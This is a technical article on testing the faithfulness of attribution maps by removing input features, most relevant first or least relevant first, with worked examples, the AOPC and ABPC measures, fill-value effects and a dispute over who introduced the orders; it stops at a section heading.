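# Removing the least important features first: a test of attribution maps, and the dispute over retraining

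## Attribution maps and tests that remove features

An attribution map, or saliency map, is a set of scores that indicate how much each part of an input, called a feature, mattered to one prediction of a machine-learning model. In a photograph, the features are usually pixels, and researchers display the scores as a heatmap over the picture. In text, the features are words. Engineers use the maps to debug models, and a doctor might use one to see which region of a scan led to a recommendation.

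Dozens of methods produce attribution maps, and they often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two maps of one prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They conclude that no method is free of assumptions, since each requires choices, such as how to define a feature's absence. Anyone who wants to rely on a map therefore needs a way to test it. The most common test removes features from the input in the order of their scores and records how the model's output changes. Early versions removed the highest-scored features first. Later versions removed the lowest-scored features first, and the argument for this begins with a weakness in the original test.

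### The methods that recur

The plain gradient is the oldest of the methods. Given an image $x$, a classifier computes a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$, and the derivative of that score with respect to a pixel measures how much a tiny change in the pixel would change the score. In a linear model, the size of a weight gives the importance of its pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied this reasoning to convolutional networks by treating the gradient as the weights of a linear approximation around one image. For each pixel, they took the absolute value of the derivative in each of the three colour channels and kept the largest.

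A gradient can be zero at a feature that matters a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero. The output climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only thing that the output depends on. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the input with a baseline $x'$ that stands for absence, such as a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line between the two:

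$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, this gives $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, the whole change. In general the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of the scores.

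*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which alters the backward pass that computes the gradient. At each ReLU unit, the method blocks the signal if either the incoming gradient or the unit's input is negative. The resulting maps are sharper than plain gradient maps, but they no longer show the true gradient.

Another family of methods adds noise to the image. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues observed in *SmoothGrad* (2017) that the gradient can fluctuate strongly between images that look identical to a person. SmoothGrad therefore makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, computes a map for each copy and averages the maps. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each map before averaging. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues describe it in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) as an unpublished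 variant that is the default in the public SmoothGrad code. VarGrad, which Adebayo and colleagues define in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), takes the variance of the noisy maps instead of their mean. Seo and colleagues write that variance in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, so VarGrad equals SmoothGrad-Squared minus the square of SmoothGrad.

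*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer of an image network, where each feature map shows where in the picture a learned pattern occurs. The method weights each feature map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to the values in that map, sums the weighted maps, and sets negative totals to zero. The result is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 cells for the networks the paper describes.

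Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), described in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), doesn't use gradients. It starts from the output score and distributes it backwards one layer at a time. In the basic rule, each neuron's share is divided among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores sum to the model's output.

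These methods differ in whether a score can be negative.

| Method | Sign of the scores |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Signed as computed, but common practice keeps only the size |
| Guided backpropagation | Signed at the pixels, after the backward pass has discarded negative signals |
| Integrated Gradients | Signed |
| SmoothGrad | Signed if the maps that it averages are signed |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | Never negative |
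| VarGrad | Never negative |
| Grad-CAM | Never negative |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Signed |

The meaning of a negative score depends on the method. In LRP it marks evidence against the class, while in a gradient map it only means that making the pixel brighter would lower the class score. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a ball, which would have negative gradients if it were dark on a bright background and positive ones if it were white on a dark background, though it is equally good evidence in both pictures. They found that absolute values gave clearer maps for photographs.

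Whether scores can be negative also determines which features rank lowest. If scores are never negative, the lowest-ranked features are those the method scores as irrelevant. In a signed map, irrelevant features score near zero and fall somewhere in the middle, while the lowest-ranked features are the strongest evidence against the prediction. A test that removes the lowest-ranked features first will therefore remove a different kind of feature depending on the map.

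### Faithfulness, and the missing answer key

Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model actually uses, which is separate from whether the map looks sensible to a person. Some papers call it fidelity, including *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019). *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) applied LRP to an older type of image classifier, built on statistics of small image patches. In photographs of boats, most of the relevance fell on the water below the boat. This is probably a good map of a classifier that had learned to recognise boats by their surroundings, even though a viewer might call it a bad one. A removal test had already shown that LRP ordered regions better than chance for this classifier.

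The same difficulty undermines the obvious check of drawing a box around the object and measuring how much of the score falls inside. Context and empty space can both be real evidence. On handwritten digits, Bach and colleagues found that LRP gave high scores to the blank area at the top of a 4, because a stroke there would have made it a 9.

Checking an attribution map against a correct answer would require a list of the features the model relied on, and as Hooker and colleagues remark, anyone who had that list would not need the map. Tomsett and colleagues tried to create correct answers by generating images from known rules that determined the right map. This limited them to very simple models, and the results did not carry over to larger ones.

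Sundararajan and colleagues instead argued from axioms, properties that any reasonable method should have. Axioms can rule methods out, but they cannot show that a map is faithful. Tomsett and colleagues note that a useless map, one giving every pixel the same score, satisfies several of the proposed axioms. Faithfulness therefore has to be tested with experiments on the model itself.

### A removal test, step by step

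The basic experiment runs as follows.

1. Compute the map for one input and sort the features from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Overwrite the first few features in that order with a fill value, for example black, the mean colour of the dataset, random noise or a blend of the neighbouring pixels.
3. Run the model on the altered input and record its output, usually the score of the class it originally predicted.
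4. Overwrite more features and run the model again, until some chosen share of the input is gone. Average over many inputs and plot the output against the share removed.
5. Repeat the procedure with the features in random order. This is the random baseline.

This is highest-first removal, known in the literature as MoRF ("most relevant first"). It is also a frozen-model test, because the model keeps its original weights. If the map is faithful, the output should fall quickly, and faster than under the random baseline.

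Suppose, for example, that a model adds up four features that contribute 4, 3, 1 and 0, for an output of 8, and that the fill value is zero. A perfect map ranks the features in that order, and removing them from the top gives outputs of 8, 4, 1, 0 and 0. The worst possible map reverses the ranking, which gives 8, 8, 7, 4 and 0. Random orders average 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0. All the curves begin and end at the same points, and only the path between them depends on the map.

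Real images have no pixel value that means "nothing here", so the tester must choose a fill. Bach and colleagues warned that a grey box may hide a flower well but would hardly hide a grey road or the fur of a koala. The choice of fill can also change which attribution method scores best. Tomsett and colleagues ran highest-first removal on a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, once with the dataset mean as the fill and once with random colours. The gradient multiplied by the pixel value scored best with the mean, while SHAP, a method based on a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, scored best with random colours. They suggest that one reason is that painting over an edge with a single colour leaves a visible edge with altered contrast, whereas random colours break it up.

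### Pixel flipping

Bach and colleagues introduced their version of the test in 2015, in the same paper as LRP, and called it pixel flipping. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixels are almost all black or white, and coded the two colors as 1 and −1. They removed a pixel by multiplying its value by −1, which switched it between black and white. The network they used classified 99.2% of digits correctly.

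Flipping the highest-scored pixels first made the score for the true digit drop sharply, and the threes turned into eights. Flipping only high-scored pixels outside the digit's strokes also made the score drop fast, which supports the LRP result that blank areas counted as evidence.

They then sorted the pixels by the absolute value of their scores and flipped those closest to zero first. The score for the true digit declined much more slowly. This test already used the idea behind lowest-first removal, that a good map should also identify the pixels that don't matter. The procedure differs slightly, because the lowest scores in an LRP map are strongly negative rather than close to zero.

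The researchers tested negative scores in a separate experiment. They took images of threes, computed the map for the wrong answer 8, and flipped the pixels that counted most heavily against 8. The network classified the threes as eights at some intermediate share of flipped pixels. Turning fours into nines worked less well. The score for 9 rose only moderately, and the altered digits looked like a noisy blob on a stick.

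Bach and colleagues called the analysis semi-quantitative and the method a "starting point". They admitted that digits favoured their approach somewhat, because a network learns the task well and probably relies on much the same shapes as people do. Flipping also requires pixels with only two possible values, so it doesn't work on colour photographs.

### The area over the perturbation curve

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to photographs and gave it the form that most later work starts from. A map puts the regions of an image in an order $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_L$, from most to least relevant. Beginning with the intact image $x^{(0)} = x$, each step destroys one more region:

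$$x^{(k)} = g\left(x^{(k-1)}, r_k\right)$$

Here $g$ is the operation that removes the information at one location. The summary number is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), the average drop in the output over all steps and all images:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\left(x^{(0)}\right) - f\left(x^{(k)}\right) \right\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the mean over the images. When the highest-ranked features are removed first, a larger area is better. In the four-feature example above, the perfect map has an area of 5.4, a random order averages 4, and the reversed map has an area of 2.6.

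Samek and colleagues chose a $g$ that fills a patch of 9 by 9 pixels with uniformly random values. They reasoned that a region should count as relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score, and they did not want the result to depend on one specialised way of erasing information. Each patch covered 0.157% of the image. They removed the first 100 patches, or 15.7% of the image, and repeated the process ten times to reduce noise. They did this for 5,040 images from each of three datasets: ILSVRC2012, which mostly shows objects, and SUN397 and MIT Places, which show scenes. They used two existing networks, one for the objects and one for both sets of scenes.

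Of the three kinds of map they compared, LRP had the largest area on all three datasets. Deconvolution came second and clearly beat the random baseline. It is related to guided backpropagation, and also sends a signal backwards through the network and drops its negative part. Sensitivity maps, which are plain gradients without their sign, came last and did worse than random order on SUN397.

Several of the people who ran this comparison had also invented LRP, and they addressed the concern that the test might favor it. They argued that the test assumes only that a good map ranks regions by relevance, and that it doesn't reward LRP's conservation rule. That seems right, but it is only a partial answer. They also conceded that gradients measure something slightly different. Gradients show what change would make the image more or less like a car, while the test measures which regions make it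 look like a car now. A poor result for the gradient on this test is therefore weaker evidence against it than the ranking suggests.

The area has two further limits. First, it depends on the model as well as the map. When Samek and colleagues followed a network through its training on CIFAR-10, the area and the network's performance moved together, so areas are comparable only between maps of the same model. Second, the test removes only 15.7% of the image, so it examines only the top of the ranking. Randomly shuffling the order of the remaining 84% would not change the result. Samek and colleagues said they were not concerned with the order among the irrelevant regions.

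### Lost evidence or a strange input

The gradient maps failed on SUN397, but with the same network they beat random order on MIT Places, at least over the first patches. Samek and colleagues attribute the difference to the network's training on MIT Places. The SUN397 photographs were unlike its training data, so the gradients described the network's behaviour on kinds of images for which training had not shaped it properly.

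But SUN397 consists of ordinary photographs. A picture with a hundred squares of coloured static is surely much further from anything in the training data. If switching to another photo collection can disrupt the gradients, the altered images may well disrupt the output that the test measures.

Sundararajan and colleagues objected in 2017 that the output may fall because the removed pixels carried evidence for the class, or because the altered image resembles nothing in the network's training data. Such a mismatch between training and test data is called distribution shift. When it happens, the network's response reveals little about the evidence. The researchers added that linear models are less affected because removing a feature from a sum does not cause strange interactions, which is why the four-feature example behaves so well. For deep networks, they could think of no experiment that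 would distinguish the effects of altering the data, faults in the model and faults in the map.

When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, the accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks that they trained from scratch on images altered in the same way classified most of them correctly. The remaining pixels therefore still held usable evidence, but the frozen network could not use it in that form. They argue that a fill value is uninformative only to a model that has learned to treat it that way.

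Comparison with the random baseline does not remove the problem, because altering the images does not lower every curve by the same amount. The damage depends on where the patches fall, which the map determines. One map might get a large area by finding the evidence, and another by placing its patches where they confuse the network most. A gentler fill value may help, but as Tomsett and colleagues observe, nobody can tell beforehand which fill will keep an image close to the training data. One response is to start by removing the features that the map ranks as least important, which should not lower the network's output if the map is good. The other is to retrain the network on the altered images, so that they match its training data.

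## Removing the least important features first: definition and origin

In lowest-first removal, the tester overwrites features in order from the lowest score to the highest. If the map is faithful, the early steps destroy only features that the model barely uses. The output should then stay near its original value until late in the test, rather than falling early as it should in highest-first removal.

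Samek and colleagues defined this procedure in an appendix to the first version of their paper, a preprint of September 2015, and named it "least relevant first", or LeRF. With the regions $r_1, \dots, r_L$ and the removal operation $g$ as before, the recursion is:

$$x^{(0)}_{\mathrm{LeRF}} = x, \qquad x^{(k)}_{\mathrm{LeRF}} = g\left(x^{(k-1)}_{\mathrm{LeRF}}, r_{L+1-k}\right)$$

This procedure is the same as the highest-first version except that it destroys the regions in reverse order, from $r_L$, the least relevant, to $r_1$, the most relevant. Samek and colleagues expected the class information to remain "very stable" for small $k$ and to drop quickly towards zero only as $k$ approached $L$.

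### The area between the curves

The same appendix combines the two orders in one number, the area between perturbation curves (ABPC):

$$\mathrm{ABPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\left(x^{(k)}_{\mathrm{LeRF}}\right) - f\left(x^{(k)}_{\mathrm{MoRF}}\right) \right\rangle$$

Tomsett and colleagues compute the AOPC, the average drop in the output, once removing the top features first and once removing the bottom features first. A good map has a large AOPC in the first case and a small one in the second. The ABPC is the first AOPC minus the second, which equals the average gap between the lowest-first and highest-first outputs, so a larger ABPC is better.

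For the model $f = 3a + 2b + 0.5c + 0d$, with every input equal to 1 and a fill value of 0, a correct map ranks the features $a, b, c, d$. A bad map might swap $a$ and $d$, putting the useless feature first and the most useful one last.

| Features removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct map, highest-first | 5.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct map, lowest-first | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
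| Gap | 0 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Swapped map, highest-first | 5.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Swapped map, lowest-first | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap | 0 | −3 | −1.5 | −3 | 0 |

The correct map's gaps add up to 10.5 over five points, so its ABPC is 2.1. The swapped map's gaps add up to −7.5, which gives an ABPC of −1.5.

For any model, the expected area between the two curves is zero when the ranking is random, because the reverse of a random order is also a random order and so both curves have the same average. Zero is therefore the natural dividing line between rankings that are better than random and those that are worse. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) proves the corresponding result for its own pair of curves, whether or not the features interact.

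### A measure of the removal process

In the appendix, Samek and colleagues used the ABPC to choose a fill value. They wanted removing relevant regions to destroy the class information and removing irrelevant ones to leave it intact. A fill that changes the image too little leaves class information in the relevant regions, while one that takes the image far from the training data destroys that information even when it replaces only irrelevant regions.

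They compared four fills on the SUN397 photographs of scenes, using LRP maps throughout and reading the output from the network's last linear layer:

- uniformly random colours;
- random colours from a Dirichlet distribution, which they fitted to the colour statistics of real images;
- the average colour at each pixel's position across all images;
- a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels.

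Blurring removed hardly any information. Even when the most relevant regions were blurred first, the curve stayed fairly flat and the network could still classify the images. Replacing regions with the average colour did not produce an abrupt drop either. Both kinds of random colour gave much larger areas, which supported the choice of uniform noise for the main experiments.

The blur result applies only to a weak blur. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, point out that a standard deviation of 3 preserves information from the original image. They used 10 instead, which brought the probability of the target class to about zero.

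The measure itself also poses a difficulty because, as Samek and colleagues acknowledged, the area reflects the quality of the map, of the scoring function and of the removal process all at once. Comparing fills therefore requires trusting the map, and vice versa. A fill can also score higher simply because it lowers the output further. In the four-feature example, a fill of −1 instead of 0 doubles the effect of every removal and raises the ABPC of the correct map from 2.1 to 4.2, although the ranking is the same and −1 is evidence against the class rather than an absence of evidence. A similar effect may have helped the random colours on SUN397, since they made the lowest-first curve fall more steeply too.

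Dividing by the range of the output removes part of this effect. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026), which applies both removal orders to units of a three-dimensional scan, reports normalised versions of the AOPC and the ABPC because the range of scores varies between scans. It also removes units with the same operation it used to compute the map, so the result shows whether the map is faithful to that operation. This claim is narrower but clearer than a claim about faithfulness in general.

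### Deleting words

Text was an early application. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, trained a convolutional network that sorted newsgroup posts into twenty topics with 80.19% accuracy. They deleted a word by setting the vector that represents it to zero. They compared LRP with a map made from squared gradients, using the 4,963 test documents that had at least 100 words.

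They deleted words from documents that the network had classified correctly, starting with the highest-scoring words. Accuracy fell fastest with LRP, second fastest with the gradient map, and clearly more slowly with random deletion.

They used the opposite order only for documents the network had misclassified, computing each word's relevance to the true topic and deleting the lowest-scored words first. If the map is good, accuracy should rise, because a signed map gives its lowest scores to words that are evidence against the true topic. Deleting the lowest-scored LRP words did raise accuracy. Deleting the words with the smallest squared gradients had less effect than deleting words at random.

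The procedure is the same, but a good curve in this experiment looks very different from the one Samek and colleagues described. They wanted a curve that starts flat, and the gradient map did well by that standard because it found words that did not matter. Arras and colleagues ranked it below LRP because they were looking for words that hurt the classification. They explain the difference between the two methods partly by the signs of the scores. LRP gave "ride" a strongly negative score when the topic in question was not motorcycles, while the gradient map, which has no negative scores, highlighted it as mildly relevant.

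The four-feature model's output also rises before it falls if $d$ counts against the class. With $f = 3a + 2b + 0.5c - d$, lowest-first removal with a correct signed map gives outputs of 4.5, 5.5, 5, 3 and 0. A tester who expects a flat start should therefore first check whether the map has negative scores.

The same five researchers described the procedure more generally in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016), noting that words can be deleted from the most relevant to the least or in the reverse order. They deleted up to 50 words per document and repeated the experiments on three networks, whose filters covered one, two or three consecutive words. They also added a third experiment on misclassified documents, in which they computed each word's relevance to the *wrong* topic that the network had chosen and deleted the highest-scored words first. This also raised accuracy, and LRP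 again had the largest effect. Deleting words that support a wrong answer thus has a similar effect to deleting words that count against the right one, but only the second method starts with the lowest-scored words.

*Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) applied the two-way scheme to a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word. It deleted the highest-scoring words first in correctly classified sentences and the lowest-scoring words first in misclassified ones. In both cases, deleting words in the order given by LRP again had the strongest effect.

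Recent work on language models again uses both orders on the same inputs. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) masks a growing share of the input tokens (words or pieces of words) in highest-first, lowest-first and random order. At each step it measures the model's score for the token it originally predicted, or how closely a newly generated text matches the original one. It divides each value by the value for the intact input, so every curve starts at 1.

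### Who introduced the order

Later papers disagree about where lowest-first removal came from. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, write that Hooker and colleagues mentioned it first. Tomsett and colleagues cite a 2017 publication by Arras and colleagues. Brunke and colleagues credit Samek and colleagues with both highest-first and lowest-first removal. *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (2022) does too, and renames the two orders "most important first" and "least important first".

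The dates support crediting Samek and colleagues with the test. Their preprint appeared in September 2015, before the first of the text papers and about three years before the paper by Hooker and colleagues. The pixel-flipping experiment that started with scores near zero is slightly older, but it was only a forerunner of the test.

Hooker and colleagues introduced keep and retrain, which trains a new model on data that retain only the highest-scored features. An appendix by Cai and colleagues makes clear that they had this method in mind. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) correctly describes keep and retrain as the LeRF approach with retraining, since the removal order came first and retraining was added later.

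The publication history may explain the confusion. When Samek and colleagues published their paper in a journal, they left out lowest-first removal and the ABPC, and added an appendix on the size of the removed regions. Cai and colleagues cite the journal version, so a reader who looks up the citation will find only highest-first removal.

### When the two orders carry the same information

For one class of models, removing features in both orders, most important first and least important first, gives only one piece of evidence about an attribution map rather than two.

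Suppose that the model is additive, meaning that its output is a constant plus a separate contribution from each feature. Remove the $k$ lowest-ranked features from one copy of the input, and the $L-k$ highest-ranked features from another. Every feature is now intact in exactly one copy and overwritten in the other. Adding the two outputs therefore counts each feature once with its original value and once with its fill value:

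$$f\left(x^{(k)}_{\mathrm{LeRF}}\right) + f\left(x^{(L-k)}_{\mathrm{MoRF}}\right) = f(x) + f(x_{\mathrm{fill}})$$

Here $x_{\mathrm{fill}}$ is the input with every feature overwritten. In the first example, the right-hand side is $5.5 + 0$. The output is 5.5 after one lowest-first removal and 0 after three highest-first removals. After two removals each, the outputs are 5 and 0.5, which also sum to 5.5. The swapped map satisfies the same equation, with $2 + 3.5 = 5.5$ after two removals each.

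Averaging over all values of $k$ gives a relation between the areas:

$$\mathrm{AOPC}_{\mathrm{MoRF}} + \mathrm{AOPC}_{\mathrm{LeRF}} = f(x) - f(x_{\mathrm{fill}})$$

The two areas are 3.8 and 1.7 for the correct map and 2 and 3.5 for the swapped map, and each pair adds up to 5.5. With an additive model, any gain a map makes in one removal order is matched by an equal gain in the other, so the ABPC must rank maps the same way as the ordinary AOPC.

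This only works if both curves run to the end, because the equation pairs the beginning of one curve with the end of the other. Many tests stop early. Samek and colleagues altered at most 15.7% of each image, and over such a short range the two orders cover different parts of the ranking. Suppose that a map of the four-feature model swaps $c$ and $d$, and the tester stops after one removal. The highest-first output is 2.5 with or without the mistake, but the lowest-first output is 5 instead of 5.5, so only lowest-first removal reveals the mistake.

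### When the two orders disagree

With complete curves, the orders can disagree only if the model is not additive in the features as the test removes them. The clearest cause is interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose again that all inputs are 1 and the fill is 0. In the model $4ab + c$, the features $a$ and $b$ contribute 4 when both are present and nothing otherwise. In the model $4\max(a,b) + c$, they are redundant because either one alone contributes the full 4.

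| Model | Ranking | Highest-first | Lowest-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4ab + c$ | $a, b, c$ | 5, 1, 1, 0 | 5, 4, 0, 0 |
| $4ab + c$ | $a, c, b$ | 5, 1, 0, 0 | 5, 1, 0, 0 |
| $4\max(a,b) + c$ | $a, b, c$ | 5, 5, 1, 0 | 5, 4, 4, 0 |
| $4\max(a,b) + c$ | $a, c, b$ | 5, 5, 4, 0 | 5, 5, 4, 0 |

In the first model, highest-first removal favours the ranking $a, c, b$, because $b$ contributes nothing once $a$ is gone, so removing $c$ next is better. Lowest-first removal favours $a, b, c$, which keeps the pair together for longer. The second model reverses this. Highest-first removal favours the map that marks both copies of the evidence as important, since the output does not fall until both are gone. Lowest-first removal favours the map that marks only one copy, because one copy is enough to sustain the output.

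I would be wrong to call either ranking *the* faithful one.

Highest-first removal measures how much the model loses without the top features, and lowest-first removal measures how well it does with only those features. The two tests are equivalent in an additive model, but in a model with interactions there may be no single ranking that scores well on both.

Saturation is a milder cause. Suppose that the output of the original four-feature model cannot exceed 2.5, much as a probability cannot exceed 1. Highest-first removal then gives outputs of 2.5, 2.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 whether the map ranks $a$ or $b$ first. Lowest-first removal can distinguish the two maps, because after three removals the output is 2.5 if $a$ remains and 2 if $b$ remains.

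A ceiling of this kind can hide differences between maps, but it cannot make the two orders favour opposite rankings of the whole input. If the output rises with the sum of the contributions, keeping the largest contributions always gives the highest output and removing them gives the lowest. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* shows that Integrated Gradients finds the best order for any smoothly increasing function of an additive model. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) reports a similar result for logistic regression with Shapley values, the game-theory rule behind SHAP. It suggests that the test should remain useful for complex models because their predictions often resemble those of simple ones. This is reasonable, but it gives little reason to trust the test on inputs where a complex model does something a simple one could not.

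The fill value can also make the curves differ, because an artificial patch may lower the output wherever it is placed. This is the main argument for removing the low-ranked features first.

### Insertion and sufficiency

Two well-known tests are lowest-first removal under other names. The first is the insertion test, which Petsiuk and colleagues used in 2018 to evaluate maps from RISE, the attribution method they introduced that year. RISE covers an image with thousands of random masks and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the class probability high. The insertion test starts with an image made entirely of fill and restores the original pixels from the highest score down. Petsiuk and colleagues also used a deletion test, which is highest-first removal.

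An image with the top $j$ pixels restored and fill everywhere else is the same as the original with its $L-j$ lowest-scored pixels removed. The insertion curve is therefore the lowest-first curve read from right to left, with the same area under it. For the correct map of the four-feature model, insertion gives 0, 3, 5, 5.5 and 5.5. Brunke and colleagues also treat insertion and lowest-first removal as equivalent.

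The equivalence requires both procedures to use the same fill, and that fill must not depend on the order of removal. A blur meets the second condition if the tester computes it once from the original image, but not if the tester recomputes it from the altered image at each step. RISE uses plain grey for deletion and a blurred image for insertion, so the equivalence does not hold for its two curves, and the gap between them is not an ABPC in the original sense. Brunke and colleagues also note that the blur in RISE can leave the probability of the target class well above zero, so an insertion curve may start high.

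The second test is the sufficiency score in ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020. In ERASER, an explanation is a selection of words called a rationale. Sufficiency is the model's probability for its predicted class on the full text minus its probability for that class on the rationale alone, so lower is better. If the rationale consists of the $k$ highest-scored words, the probability on the rationale is the lowest-first output after $L-k$ removals. Sufficiency thus corresponds to one point on the lowest-first curve if both tests remove words in the same way. ERASER's companion score, comprehensiveness, is the drop in probability when the rationale is removed, which corresponds to one point on the highest-first curve.

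For an additive model, the two scores of any rationale add up to the total drop, $f(x) - f(x_{\mathrm{fill}})$, so once the total is known, either score determines the other. This need not hold when features interact. Take $a$ alone as the rationale. In $4ab + c$, removing $a$ lowers the output by 4 of its 5 units, but keeping only $a$ lowers it by all 5, because $a$ is needed for most of the output but produces none of it alone. In $4\max(a,b) + c$, removing $a$ leaves the output unchanged, and keeping only $a$ lowers it by just 1.

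## Why the order matters when removal leaves artifacts

Samek and colleagues used lowest-first removal to compare fill values, and Arras and colleagues used it to find words that counted against a topic. Several later papers used it for a different reason, which Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) gave in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*. They argued that overwriting pixels leaves artifacts in the image, and that these distort the result less when the lowest-ranked pixels are removed first.

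### The argument, premise by premise

Replacing a pixel in the middle of a photograph with black creates a sharp edge, which can change a network's output even if the original pixel carried no evidence. The total length of these edges depends on how scattered the removed pixels are. A hundred black pixels that do not touch have 400 pixel-sides of edge in total, while a solid 10-by-10 block has 40.

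Removing pixels in random order scatters the removals across the image, which creates many edges. The model's output can then fall about as fast as it does when the pixels a real map ranks highest are removed first. Srinivas and Fleuret saw this with several attribution methods when they tested VGG-16, a standard image network, on ImageNet. They noticed the same effect in earlier experiments by Samek and colleagues.

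When the highest-ranked features are removed first, a large fall in the output counts as success, so every edge created by the removal raises a map's score. Removing the lowest-ranked features first rewards a small change instead, so needless disturbance lowers the score. The made-up numbers below split the fall in output into two parts.

| Order | Map | Evidence lost | Damage from edges | Fall in output |
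|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-first | Real map | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Highest-first | Random order | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Lowest-first | Real map | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest-first | Random order | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Only lowest-first removal, not highest-first, distinguishes the real map from the random order here. If the effects of lost information and of artifacts are never negative, a small fall means that both are small, whereas a large fall could come from either one. A good lowest-first result is a small fall, so it is harder to get by accident than a good highest-first result.

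Comparing two real maps is less reliable. Suppose another map loses 0.5 of evidence in the lowest-first test but causes only 0.2 of damage, because its low scores form one solid area. The output falls by 0.7, so this map beats the real map in the table even though it ranks the evidence less well. Srinivas and Fleuret wrote only that their order "partially decouples" artifacts from the removal of important pixels, and the argument supports no stronger claim.

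### The test on ImageNet

The same paper introduced an attribution method, FullGrad. In a network with ReLU units, the output is the sum of each input value times its gradient, plus contributions from the biases, the constants that the neurons add. FullGrad includes both parts. It takes the absolute value of each contribution, enlarges the maps from the inner layers to the size of the image and adds everything together.

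Srinivas and Fleuret compared FullGrad with Grad-CAM, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, and added random order to show how much change the artifacts cause. They blackened the $k$% of pixels with the lowest scores in images from the ImageNet validation set, ran VGG-16 on the result, and measured the change in the output for the class it had been most confident about:

$$\frac{\left|f\left(x^{(k)}\right) - f(x)\right|}{\left|f(x)\right|}$$

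FullGrad caused the smallest change. Because this version of the test takes the absolute value of the change, a rise in the output counts against a map as much as a fall. The test would therefore penalise a map that puts the evidence against a class at the bottom, as Arras and colleagues wanted.

The result is weaker evidence for FullGrad than it looks because, as Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge, the processing of the map suited the test. A version of FullGrad that kept the signs did better at turning a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels, but worse on the removal tests. They advise practitioners to choose the processing according to the measure that matters for their application. This is sensible advice, but a high score then partly reflects processing chosen with that score in mind.

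### Papers that adopted the order

*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh et al., 2019) introduced PruneGrad, which switches off the neurons that contribute least to a prediction and then takes the gradient of the remaining network. The paper tested attribution maps by removing the lowest-scored pixels first, and cited Srinivas and Fleuret for the claim that removing the highest-scored pixels first is more prone to artifacts. This claim goes a little further than their original argument. Blackening a thousand pixels creates edges in either order, but the order affects whether those edges help or hurt the map's score.

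Khakzar and colleagues also interpreted the test more narrowly, as a measure of specificity, or whether the pixels with low scores are really unimportant. They used a separate test with retraining to evaluate the top of the ranking. Removing the pixels that PruneGrad scored lowest changed the output least on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs.

Ying, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks from Excitations*, used both orders on VGG-16 and an older network, AlexNet. They removed at most 1% of the pixels highest-first, because they believed such small changes avoid the trouble with edges, and up to 10% lowest-first. Guided backpropagation did best over most of the highest-first range and extremely badly lowest-first. A map that does well by scattering damage would produce this pattern, but the signs of the scores could also produce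 it. For their own method, Ying and colleagues removed the pixels with scores closest to zero. If they instead began with the most negative scores for guided backpropagation, they would have removed some of the pixels it responds to most strongly.

### An edge detector wins

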